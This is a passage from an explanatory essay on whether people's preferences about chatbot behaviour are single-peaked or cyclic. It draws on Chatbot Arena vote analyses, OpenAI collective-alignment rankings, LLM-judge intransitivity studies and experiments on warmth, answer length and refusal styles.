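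### Predicting individuals and predicting the crowd

CoVal gives each response a score based on which criteria it satisfies and how highly people rated them. The score is the same for everyone, as in the shared models of the previous section. To test it, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank three responses, two of them new, to each of up to 20 prompts. Individuals preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings into one order for each prompt, the scores matched that order on about 75% of pairs.

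The second figure is higher because averaging removes disagreement between people. If six of ten people prefer one response and four prefer another, a score that favors the first matches the crowd's order perfectly. But it correctly predicts the preferences of only six people, which is the most that any score that is the same for everyone could achieve.

The two figures would be consistent if, for example, 72% of raters took the more popular side on every pair. The score would match that side 75% of the time, so it would correctly predict about 0.75 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.28 = 61% of individual choices. Two raters chosen at random would agree on about 60% of pairs. If most of the score's errors are on closely divided pairs, which seems likely, raters probably agreed even less often than in this example. Hitzig and colleagues calculated the actual agreement between raters but published it only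 as a line on a chart.

On the original four responses, the scores matched the crowd's order on only 61% of pairs, or 58% for CoVal-core, which is little better than the 50% expected by chance. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two studies are hard to compare because they used such different responses. The original four were written to represent different opinions. In the second study, one response was the crowd's earlier favorite and the other two were attempts to improve it, and people with opposing views can agree that a fuller answer is better.

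### Testing for a shared axis

A test of single-peakedness should use the original rankings. Four responses can be ordered along a line in 12 ways, counting mirror images as one. For each prompt, an analyst would count how many people's rankings are single-peaked on each ordering and keep the ordering that fits the most people. The analyst would then repeat this with random rankings and compare the results.

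A random ranking of four options has a one-in-three chance of fitting any given axis, but choosing the best of 12 axes afterward raises the number that fit. For a prompt with 17 raters, the approximate benchmarks are:

| Benchmark | Raters who fit the best axis |
|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 6 of 17 |
| Average for random rankings | 9 of 17 |
| Number that random rankings reach on about 2% of prompts | 12 of 17 |
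| Average if everyone ranks the same response last and the others at random | 13 of 17 |

A single prompt would need about 12 fitting raters to make chance an unlikely explanation. Across all 986 prompts, about 20 should reach that number by chance, but even a small rise in the average above nine would be easy to detect.

The last row shows that rankings can fit an axis more often than random ones without people sharing an axis. If everybody dislikes one response, the average is 13 even if no axis organizes people's opinions about the other three. A fairer comparison would use simulated raters who share one set of scores for the four responses, estimated from the real rankings, and differ only by chance. If real people fitted an axis more often than these simulated raters, a shared axis would be a plausible explanation.

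The conflicting criteria suggest one way in which people might not fit a single axis. The question about basic income could have three answers, one in favor, one balanced and one against. The natural axis puts the balanced answer in the middle, but a person who mainly wants the chatbot to take a clear stance might rank that answer last, which is a double-peaked preference. People who want neutrality would rank the balanced answer first, and some would put the answer in favor last while others put the answer against last. Each answer would then be somebody's last choice, so no axis would fit everyone. But participants on average rated a one-sided stance negatively, so most of them might still fit the natural axis.

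### One axis for many prompts

Even if each prompt had a good axis, the hundreds of axes could be unrelated. The responses differ from prompt to prompt, so to test for a shared axis, an analyst would need to order each prompt's responses by a common property, such as how cautious they are, without looking at the rankings. A random ranking would fit that order only 33% of the time, because the analyst could no longer pick the best-fitting of the 12 possible axes.

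The choice of property matters. Neutrality is an obvious candidate because it comes up in the criteria for both basic income and hiring. But on an axis from neutral to opinionated, the answers for and against basic income are at the same end. People who want an opinionated chatbot may disagree about which opinion it should have, and representing that disagreement would take a second dimension.

People may also share an axis without having stable positions on it. The same person might want neutrality about basic income but a moral objection to sexist hiring. Each participant reviewed up to 20 prompts, so an analyst could test for stability by comparing each person's positions on two halves of their prompts, as with the five-country survey. Low-rank models showed almost no stable personal tastes in Community Alignment, but its researchers' prompts excluded politics and other contested subjects.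 OpenAI chose its prompts because people might disagree about them, so stable differences, if they exist, should be easier to find there.

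## Cycles in votes between language models

On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a leaderboard with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each language model a single score. A majority cycle in these votes would rule out single-peakedness on every axis. Researchers have found that one score per model doesn't quite fit the votes, but the misfit is small and can occur without a majority cycle.

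### Why scores cannot represent a cycle

The odds that model A beats model B are the chance that A wins divided by the chance that it loses. In the Bradley-Terry model, the natural logarithm of these odds equals A's score minus B's score. A 50% win rate has log odds of 0 and a 60% win rate has log odds of 0.405. The log odds that B beats A are the same number with the opposite sign.

Suppose we go from A to B to C and back to A, adding up the log odds along the way. If every model has one score, the total is

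(s_A - s_B) + (s_B - s_C) + (s_C - s_A) = 0

In a majority cycle, A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. All three log odds are then positive, so they can't add up to zero, and no set of scores can reproduce them. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves the converse, that if the log odds add up to zero around every loop, some set of scores reproduces all the win rates exactly.

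Real win rates almost never add up to exactly zero. A Hodge decomposition measures how far they are from doing so. It finds the scores whose differences come closest to the observed log odds, counting pairs with more votes more heavily, and treats whatever is left over as the cyclic part. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 55% of the time. With equal numbers of votes, the decomposition looks like this:

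| | Win rate | Log odds | Part from scores | Cyclic part | Win rate from scores alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 0.405 | 0.202 | 0.203 | 55% |
| B against C | 60% | 0.405 | 0.202 | 0.203 | 55% |
| C against A | 45% | -0.201 | -0.404 | 0.203 | 40% |

The log odds add up to about 0.61 around the loop, and the method assigns a third of that to each pair. The remainders match the differences between scores of 0.404 for A, 0.202 for B and 0 for C. The cyclic share, 34% here, is the sum of the squared numbers in the cyclic column divided by the sum of the squared log odds.

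With more than three models, the cyclic part can be divided into two components. *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that comes from loops of three and another that comes from longer loops and can't be resolved locally.

### A cyclic part without a majority cycle

Although a third of the example is cyclic, it contains no majority cycle. A beats both rivals and B beats C, so the majority's order is A, B, C. The fitted scores are wrong only about the size of the majorities. For a majority cycle, C would have to win more than half its votes against A. If C won 55% of them, the cyclic share would rise to 92%. The fitted scores would still put A first and predict that A wins 53% of its votes against C.

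With three models and equal numbers of votes, a majority cycle always produces a cyclic share above one-third, but the share can approach two-thirds without a majority cycle. In a large dataset, the overall share is even less informative about majority cycles. A cycle of 51% majorities would barely affect it, because a pair with a 65% win rate contributes about 240 times as much to the total as a pair with a 51% win rate.

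A cyclic part can matter even when the majorities are consistent. In an example from Xing, A beats both B and C about 60% of the time, while B beats C about 88% of the time. A is the majority's favorite, but the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first. When all pairs have the same number of votes, the model ranks options by their average win rate. B averages 64% because it beats C so often, while A averages about 60%.

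### The size of the cyclic part in Chatbot Arena

Xing looked for a cyclic part in 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models. Xing dropped ties (31% of the votes) and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then kept the largest connected group of models. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

The cyclic share was 4.2%. Some of this must be noise, since win rates estimated from a few hundred votes would look somewhat cyclic even if the Bradley-Terry model were true. To find out how much, Xing fitted the model, used it to simulate the votes 2,000 times, and calculated the cyclic share each time. The average was 2.5%, and only 0.8% of the simulations were at least as cyclic as the real votes (p = 0.008). We can be fairly confident that no single set of scores generated these votes.

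Using one score per model loses about 0.0034 bits per comparison, the same as predicting 50% for a pair whose true win rate is about 53%. Xing's rough correction for noise reduces the loss to 0.0013 bits, the same as predicting 50% when the true win rate is about 52%.

No single loop was convincing evidence of a cycle. The most extreme loop of three models was about 3 standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable among many loops. There are also too few votes to detect most cycles. Each pair has about 200 votes on average, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so even a 55% majority is hard to distinguish from a tie. Confirming a 51% majority would take around 10,000 votes for that pair.

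The result also depends on how ties count. When Xing treated each tie as half a win for both models, the p-value rose to 0.06, and the effect was no longer significant once the analysis also included rarely compared pairs. Xing argues that ties carry little information and dilute the signal. That may be right, but a tie vote still expresses an opinion, and counting ties weakens the case against a single score.

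*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) also analyzed Chatbot Arena data and reports that voters preferred GPT-4 to each of the other selected models. However, the win rates violated stricter conditions that would have to hold if they depended on a single score for each model.

### Near-copies in a larger dataset

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models, from April 2023 to August 2024. They found that the one-score model underestimates how often the better of two closely related language models wins. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their results against the same other models implied a 60.3% win rate.

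To measure this, Bakshi and colleagues multiplied the score difference for each related pair by a number that depends on the relationship:

| Relationship | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Different sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from the same company | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |
| Unrelated models | 1 (by definition) | |

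A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70% into 76%. A separate release of 135,634 votes on 53 newer models, from April to July 2025, showed the same pattern less clearly.

Votes between near-copies are further from even than the scores imply. One explanation is that near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so a voter can focus on the few details that differ. Unrelated models differ in many ways, and the choice between them depends more on taste. Xing's explanation, that voters pay limited attention and miss differences that are hard to see, fits this result badly. If it were the main cause, votes between near-copies should be closer to even than the scores imply.

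These multipliers create a cyclic part but cannot create a majority cycle, because multiplying a score difference by a positive number changes the size of a majority without reversing it. The model with the higher score still wins. Bakshi and colleagues found that their correction hardly changed the leaderboard. The corrected ranking had a rank correlation of 0.9999 with the original, and no two sibling models swapped places.

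They also tested a model that allows cycles by giving each language model several numbers instead of one. If Chatbot Arena had strong, stable cycles, this model should have predicted held-out votes better. Flexible models like it improved predictions by at most about 0.02% overall and made them worse for pairs missing from the training data. This is better evidence against large cycles than the small cyclic share, because a pattern that doesn't help predict new votes is probably noise. Small cycles between closely matched language models could still exist.

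### Three kinds of intransitivity

Papers on AI preferences use "intransitivity" for cycles in human majorities, for inconsistent choices by one person, and for inconsistent choices by an AI model acting as a judge. Readers can easily mistake evidence of one for evidence of another.

Majority votes can form a cycle even when every voter's ranking is consistent, as Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's were. One person's choices are intransitive if they pick A over B, B over C, and C over A. The repeated PRISM ratings suggest that annotators can be inconsistent, but someone who scores the same response differently on different days hasn't necessarily made intransitive choices.

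Researchers often use AI models as judges because they are cheaper than people and can easily compare every pair of answers. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare answers to a standard set of instructions. The answers came from four sets of three language models, some closely matched and some not. The researchers counted how often a judge's three choices on one instruction were inconsistent. They showed each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results.

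| Judge | Instructions with intransitive choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9% to 22.9% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each of the three pairs would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did only slightly better than chance. The main reason seems to be position bias. On more than 96% of instructions, swapping the order of the answers reversed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices. GPT-4-Turbo was much less sensitive to order, and its choices were most often intransitive when the three language models were closely matched.

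When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's choices over all the instructions, they found no cycles in any of the 1,140 possible sets of three among 20 language models. Inconsistency on individual instructions had mostly averaged out.

None of this is evidence about people. An AI judge's circular choices come from one piece of software, not from disagreement between voters, and how often they occurred differed a lot between two models from the same company. People may also favor whichever answer they read first, but measuring how often they do requires human votes.

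### Cycles from pooled prompts

Chatbot Arena's win rates combine votes on many different prompts, and this alone can produce a cycle. Suppose there are three kinds of prompt, and everybody agrees on how three models rank on each:

| | Coding | Poetry | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

If each kind of prompt gets a third of the votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each 67% of the time. The pooled votes contain a strong majority cycle only because different models are good at different tasks, even though no two people disagree about anything.

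Pooling can hide cycles too. Suppose that on half of the prompts, majorities prefer model A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that on the other half, equally large majorities have the opposite preferences. Every pooled win rate among the three models is then 50%. A cycle in Chatbot Arena would therefore not show that people disagree about how an AI system should behave, and the lack of one does not rule out cycles on individual prompts.

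*Beyond Arrow* (2026) replaces human voters with measures of performance, such as accuracy, running time and length of output, and treats each measure as a voter choosing between language models. At least one cycle appeared in 51 of 57 subjects on a standard test of knowledge. The search covered every set of three measures and every set of three models with complete data, so it had many chances to find one.

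Pooled votes can also mix people with different rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) mainly studies AI models, but it also analyzes human votes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice in an unavoidable crash. Its model explains the votes with three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, gives priority to children and pregnant women. The second, with 26%, gives priority to people who obey the law and have high social status, such as doctors and executives. The third has the remaining 15%.

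Even rankings this different don't have to produce a cycle. If people followed these three exactly, the one with more than half of the weight would decide every majority vote. A cycle would be possible only if people often departed from the rankings or if no ranking had a majority. The weights also describe comparisons rather than people, so the same person may have followed different rankings in different dilemmas.

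*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing the best AI systems for a given prompt when majorities may be cyclic. In simulations, the method beat score-based methods with three or more voters who had different preferences, and did about as well with only one voter. The simulations show that the method helps when cycles exist, but they don't measure how often cycles occur.

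Bakshi and colleagues tried to remove the effect of pooling from the Chatbot Arena votes by dividing the prompts into 20 topics and scoring each language model separately on each topic. The fitted scores still made related models look too evenly matched. But the topics are broad, and two medical questions can favor different models.

An experiment with AI judges helps show how much pooling can matter. If each answer has one score, adding a third answer shouldn't change the odds between the original two. Bakshi and colleagues added either a near-copy of one answer or an unrelated answer of similar quality. When they pooled choices over 200 prompts, the near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled, which shifted the log odds by 0.10 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16). When they compared choices only within the same prompt, the shift was 0.03 (-0.03 to 0.09). Most of the pooled shift may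 therefore have come from combining prompts, at least for these judges.

### When theory predicts a cycle

Given how little of the Chatbot Arena data is cyclic, it may be surprising that cycles are almost certain in theory. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that the chance of at least one majority cycle among n responses to a prompt is at least

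1 - c₁ exp(-c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. This approaches 1 exponentially as the number of responses grows. The theorem requires at least three people, each with a strict ranking that they choose independently of the others. The rankings can come from either of two processes. Under impartial culture, every ranking is equally likely. Under the Luce model, each response has a positive weight, and a person picks a favorite with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The weights must all lie between two fixed positive numbers, however many responses there are.

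Cycles become likely as the number of responses grows. If three people rank three responses at random, the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or 5.6%. Thirty responses can be divided into ten separate sets of three, each with an independent chance of a cycle, so the chance that all ten avoid one is (17/18)^10, or 56%.

| Responses | Chance of at least one cycle |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% |
| 30 | at least 44% |
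| 99 | at least 85% |
| 300 | at least 99.7% |

The true chances are higher, because this calculation ignores cycles within sets that overlap.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models, which give each response a single score, will fail to represent human preferences accurately. But cycles in a large population can be much less likely than their assumptions imply. Under the Luce model, the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with the logarithm of each weight as the score. If the weights are all different, a large enough population has no majority cycles, and a reward model can represent its majorities perfectly.

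The cycles in the theorem come from asking a fixed number of people about more and more responses. When weights are confined to a fixed range, many responses are almost equally good, and a small panel's majority will differ from the population's on some pairs. If 55% of a population prefers one response, a random panel of three will have a majority for the other about 43% of the time, and a panel of 1,001 less than 0.1% of the time. Under impartial culture, the population is exactly tied on every pair, so any majority in a panel is due to who was sampled.

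Xing's simulations account for such chance cycles. A Bradley-Terry population with a limited number of votes is expected to produce a 2.5% cyclic share from noise, and only the excess suggests that the population itself departs from a single score. The theorem and the small excess are therefore consistent. The theorem would be more worrying for a developer who asks three people to compare hundreds of responses than for one who asks a thousand people to compare four.

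### A cycle below a clear winner

A cycle among some options need not affect the choice of the best one. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses. A beats B by 51% to 49%, B beats C by 51% to 49%, and C beats A by 54% to 46%. But D beats A, B and C with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote. A developer who wants the majority's favorite can choose D and ignore the cycle among the other three. D would also win a series of votes between two responses at a time, whatever the order, whereas the order decided the winner in the cycle among Ana, Ben and Chloe.

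A cycle rules out single-peakedness wherever it occurs, so no axis could fit everyone's rankings of all four responses, even though the choice between them is easy.

Under the same assumptions, Liu and colleagues also calculated the chance that some response beats all the others. It also tends to zero, but much more slowly. With three people and n responses, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so quadrupling the number of responses only halves it. For a wide range of n, then, a cycle somewhere is nearly certain but an overall winner is still fairly likely.

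When the top options form a cycle, scores are of little use for choosing among them. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) considers three options in a symmetrical cycle. All three should get the same score, but random variation in training would probably leave one slightly ahead, and the trained model would then favor it for no good reason. The paper proposes choosing among the three by lottery instead. If one option beats all the others, the method always chooses it.

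### Human rankings of the same responses

To test whether people's preferences about AI behavior are cyclic, researchers need several people to judge at least three responses to the same prompt. Chatbot Arena doesn't provide this because each prompt gets only one vote. PRISM doesn't either, because each prompt had only one annotator, and one person's numerical ratings can't form a cycle.

OpenAI's collective alignment data are much better suited to the test, because about 17 people ranked the same four responses to each prompt. An analyst could count the prompts on which no response beats each of the other three. If 17 people ranked four responses at random, this would happen on about one prompt in six.

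As with the test for a shared axis, simulated raters who share one set of scores for each prompt would be a fairer benchmark than random rankings. Many majorities would be as narrow as 9 to 8, so the simulations would produce many accidental cycles. If the real rankings contained clearly more cycles than the simulations, that would be good evidence that people's preferences about AI behavior are cyclic, because mixing different prompts could not explain the difference.

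## Adjustable settings for warmth, length and caution

The four responses to one of OpenAI's prompts have no obvious left-to-right order, so an analyst has to search for one. If a developer can set a chatbot's warmth anywhere from -1 to +1, that scale provides the order. It is still unknown whether each person's preferences are single-peaked on it. Researchers have measured average reactions to warmth, length and caution in some detail, but averages can't be used to determine this.

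### Five levels of warmth

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait. Adding a multiple of the vector while the model writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025) trained a vector for relationship-seeking, which includes humor, displays of emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in a bond with the user. They applied it to one of Meta's Llama models at strengths of -1, -0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. In a preliminary study of 297 people, the model's relationship-seeking rose steadily with the strength setting, and its replies stayed about equally coherent.

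In the main experiment, 2,028 British adults each got one of the five versions at random. They talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. On average, people found the two warm versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the two cold ones. Both ratings peaked at moderate warmth and fell at +1, and engagement was highest at +0.5. People rated the warm versions only 0.2 points more helpful, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

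The appeal of warmth also faded. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Ratings fell by about 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones. Someone who chose a setting after one conversation might therefore choose a warmer one than they would want a month later.

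(People's liking for a setting is also a poor guide to whether it is good for them. Attachment to the chatbot peaked at moderate warmth too, but the warm versions did not measurably improve anyone's emotional or social health.)

Each person used only one version, so the experiment did not measure how any individual would rank all five. The peak at +0.5 comes from comparing the ratings of five different groups of people.

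### How an average can mislead

An average can have one peak even if nobody's preferences do. Suppose Hugo and Ines try all five versions and rate them as follows:

| Warmth | -1 | -0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo | 60 | 40 | 70 | 90 | 30 |
| Ines | 20 | 60 | 50 | 70 | 40 |
| Average | 40 | 50 | 60 | 80 | 35 |

The average rises steadily to +0.5 and then falls. But Hugo's and Ines's preferences are both double-peaked, because each has a setting they like less than the settings on either side of it (-0.5 for Hugo and 0 for Ines).

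Averages have also misled researchers in this way outside AI. Psychologists often report that people like images of medium complexity best. In *Liking versus Complexity*, Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016) had 30 people rate computer-generated patterns and found that, as in earlier studies, average liking peaked at medium complexity. But when they grouped people by their ratings, one group liked the patterns less as complexity increased, and the other liked them more. A follow-up, *Decomposing Complexity Preferences for Music*, cites a later study of fractal images that found four types of people, only one of which preferred medium complexity.

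The two groups in the 2016 study were single-peaked on average, since a curve that only falls or only rises has its one peak at an end. Their example instead shows that an average can peak at a setting that is hardly anyone's favorite. If 60 people like a chatbot less the warmer it gets and 40 people like it more, the average rating can still peak in the middle. The median favorite would be the coldest setting, which would also beat the middle one by 60 votes to 40. A developer who picks the setting with the highest average rating could therefore choose very differently from one who holds a vote among the same people.

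### Answer length

PRISM gives some evidence about individuals, because each person rated up to four answers to the same prompt. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalyzed 29,347 of these ratings in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. An answer that was one standard deviation longer than the others tended to score 5.6 points higher out of 100, after accounting for which model wrote it and eleven other features, such as lists and relevance to the prompt.

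People differed in how much they rewarded length. The average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people, after adjusting for how widely each person spreads their ratings. If the weights are normally distributed, about 9% of people have a negative weight, meaning they generally prefer shorter answers. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight later, which suggests the differences are real.

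Stable tastes in length seem to exist, but they are weak compared with everything else that affects a rating, and they are of little use for predicting what someone will choose. Participants had about six conversations each, too few to estimate one person's weight well, and the best source of personal information improved predictions by only 0.13 percentage points. Eldagla and colleagues similarly found that personal weights added almost nothing.

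Chen and colleagues could not have found a favorite length, because their model assumes that the effect of length is linear on a logarithmic scale, so each person wants either the longest answer or the shortest. The answers were also short, with a median of 57 words, so someone whose favorite length is 300 words would usually have rated the longest answer highest, just like someone who always wants more.

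Data on longer answers would show whether the preference for length ever reverses. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyzed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare two chatbots. The median answer had 691 tokens (words or pieces of words). Among answers shorter than the median, a one-standard-deviation lead in length raised the odds of winning by 44.6%, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 59%. Among longer answers, the same lead raised the odds by only 6.3%, which would raise a 50% chance to about 51.5%.

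On average, extra length helps a lot at first and hardly at all later, but it doesn't clearly hurt. The votes lack user identifiers, so we can't draw a curve for each voter. The average curve could flatten because voters stop caring about length beyond a certain point, or because some want still more while others have had enough, and their votes cancel out.

Longer answers may also win because they are better. In 99.3% of the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how people judge quality, the longer answer was also the one designed to be better. The researchers generated new answers with the lengths reversed and asked returning annotators to judge the pairs again. This did not fully separate a preference for length from a preference for quality, because shortening an answer usually removes something useful.

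There is evidence that people spot a chatbot's mistakes best when its answers are medium-length. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people judged whether a chatbot's answer was correct. When it was wrong, their estimated chance of judging correctly was 54% for medium-length answers, 25% for short ones and 31% for long ones. But these figures measure how well people judged answers, not which length they preferred. Someone might prefer long answers without noticing that they make mistakes harder to spot.

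### From full help to refusal

Caution is closer to the ibuprofen dispute. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, showed 480 Americans five kinds of response to questions that could be innocent or harmful, such as which experiments one can do with household chemicals. Before each question, participants read a motive to adopt, for example that of a science teacher or of someone trying to cause a dangerous reaction. They then rated the chatbot's response from 1 to 7. The averages implied by the published estimates are:

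| Response | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full help | 5.5 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Partial help | 4.1 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Redirection to a safer topic | 2.8 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Refusal with an explanation | 2.8 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Flat refusal | 2.1 | 3.6 | 2.7 |

All three averages fall at each step from full help to partial help, then explained refusal, then flat refusal. Redirection is harder to place because it gives the user more than an explained refusal does, and so seems less cautious, but people rated it less transparent and less appropriate. If redirection is placed third, before explained refusal, those two averages have a second peak at explained refusal. Swapping the two options removes that peak. Even a scale that looks as simple as caution may therefore not have an obvious order.

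*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that explaining refusals made people more satisfied with them when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent. In the study, 599 people each evaluated 18 responses. The AI refused because it lacked reliable information, not to prevent harm. People were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, though they rated false answers less accurate than true ones. Each participant saw only explained refusals, only unexplained ones, or none, so the study can't show which kind any individual preferred.

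Some people may prefer either full help or a plain refusal to something in between. The pharmacist who ranked Answer first, Refer second and Warn last had such a preference, and it resembles the double-peaked preferences that Egan found on public policy. A plain refusal at least tells users to look elsewhere, while a vague answer may leave them thinking they have been helped. Partial help in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues was vague in just this way, since it left out specifics without admitting it. (Warn is different, because it gives the dose and adds cautions. Someone could like Warn and dislike partial help.)

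The average ratings can't rule out that such people are common. On a scale from 1 to 7, partial help would average 4.1 for satisfaction if 48% of people gave it a 1 and everyone else gave it a 7. Those 48% could all have given flat refusal a 2 and full help a 7 without contradicting the averages for those responses. The real share is probably much smaller, because ratings are rarely so extreme, but measuring it would require individual ratings.

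Each participant rated all five responses, so one could count how many rated partial help below both full help and flat refusal. But each of the four limited responses came with a different subject. Someone who rated partial help with a question about trade secrets lower than a flat refusal about household chemicals might care more about trade secrets. Zheng and colleagues varied which subject went with which response between participants, which balances the subjects in the averages but not in any one person's ratings.

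### One setting for several kinds of task

Even people who are single-peaked on every task may be double-peaked about a setting that applies to all their tasks. Suppose Jonas uses a chatbot half the time for quick questions, such as converting units, and half the time for long explanations of contracts. The chatbot has five length settings, and he has to choose one for everything. This is how much he values each:

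| Length setting | 1 (shortest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick questions | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Long explanations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 10 |

He prefers settings that give shorter answers for quick questions and longer ones for long explanations. Each row has one peak, but the total has two, and the middle setting is the worst. It gives him rambling answers to quick questions and thin explanations of contracts, whereas either extreme gets half of his tasks exactly right.

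With these values, Jonas's total has two peaks unless one kind of task is at least six times as common as the other.

The result would be different if small departures from the ideal hardly mattered and large ones mattered a lot. Suppose the loss on each task is the squared distance from the best setting for it:

| Length setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on quick questions | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
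| Loss on long explanations | 16 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total loss | 16 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 16 |

Now the total loss is smallest at the middle setting and grows steadily on either side, so Jonas's overall preferences are single-peaked. He ranks the settings for each kind of task in the same order as before, and only the size of the gaps between them has changed.

Sums of concave functions are concave, but sums of single-peaked functions need not be single-peaked. On evenly spaced settings, a function is concave if each step to the right adds no more than the previous step did. The function for quick questions is concave in the second example, where the steps change its value by -1, -3, -5 and -7, but not in the first, where they change it by -6, -2, -1 and -1. When two concave functions are added, the steps of the total also never increase, so once the total starts to fall, it keeps falling and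 can't have a second peak. (It may have a flat top if two neighboring settings tie for best.) Single-peakedness only requires that each function stop rising once it has begun to fall, and the sum of two such functions can fall and then rise again.

Whether real preferences are concave probably depends on the setting. A reply that is 10% too long takes a reader only a few extra seconds, so small misses on length may hardly matter. Small misses on caution may matter more. If a nurse needs an exact dose, an answer that leaves out only the number is almost as useless as a refusal.

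People want different settings for different tasks. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people used eight five-point sliders to adjust a chatbot's personality while they discussed a stressful deadline, a nightmare and a difficult team project. For the deadline, the largest group (47%) ended with high settings for five traits, including liveliness. Another 38% kept most traits low and mainly wanted the chatbot to be helpful. For the team project, the most common profile (58%) was high only on helpfulness and decency. Chen and colleagues likewise found that people favored longer answers more strongly when their prompts were longer or the subject was controversial.

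Both findings support one half of the argument, that the best setting varies by task. The other half depends on how much people lose when a setting misses their favorite, which can't be inferred from the favorite alone. The slider study recorded which settings people chose, not how they ranked the rest. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) compares the preferences the chatbot expressed with each user's own, but users didn't rank the possible strengths there either.

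If Jonas could choose one length for quick questions and another for explanations, his difficulty would disappear. A group could likewise vote on each kind of task separately. That would preserve the advantages of single-peaked preferences, as long as people's preferences are single-peaked for each task and the chatbot can tell the tasks apart.

### Settings that change several things

A single control can also change more than the trait it is named for. Kirk and colleagues' vector combines jokes, emotional displays and claims of personal experience, and someone might enjoy the jokes but object to a chatbot that claims to have had a childhood. In *PRISM-X* (2026), fine-tuning models on individuals' preferences made replies more flattering, more relationship-seeking and more specific, and also about 300 characters longer than the baseline of about 880.

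A control that changes several traits at once can produce preferences that aren't single-peaked if the traits change at different points on the scale. For example, a warmth control might have three settings: cool, short replies; warm, short replies; and warm, long replies. A user who wants cool, long replies gets the right tone from the first setting and the right length from the third. The second gets both wrong, so this user ranks the middle setting last, even though wanting cool, long replies is a reasonable preference.

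If all the traits change in fixed proportions, this can't happen to someone who judges replies by their distance from an ideal combination. The settings then lie on a straight line through the space of traits, and moving along it brings replies steadily closer to the ideal and then takes them steadily further away. If the proportions vary, the line bends and can approach the ideal twice. In the preliminary study of the warmth vector, relationship-seeking as a whole rose steadily, but jokes, emotion and claims of experience could still have increased at different rates.

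### An experiment that would settle the matter

A direct test would have each person rank at least four levels of one setting on the same question. With only three levels, most rankings would be single-peaked by chance. The levels also have to be far enough apart for people to notice the difference. Warmth hardly affected average ratings of helpfulness, so if people ranked the five versions by helpfulness, much of the result might be noise.

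For caution, researchers could use the ibuprofen question with four levels of response: a full answer, the same answer with warnings, general information without a dose, and a refusal with an explanation. The facts should stay the same wherever the level allows it. Researchers should also measure each response's tone and length, to tell whether people who dislike a middle level are reacting to something other than caution.

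Each person should do this for several kinds of task, such as a quick fact, a long explanation, a personal problem and a medical question. The researchers should then ask which single setting the person would want for all of them. If people's preferences are single-peaked on each task but double-peaked on the overall choice, the likely explanation is that the overall choice combines different uses.

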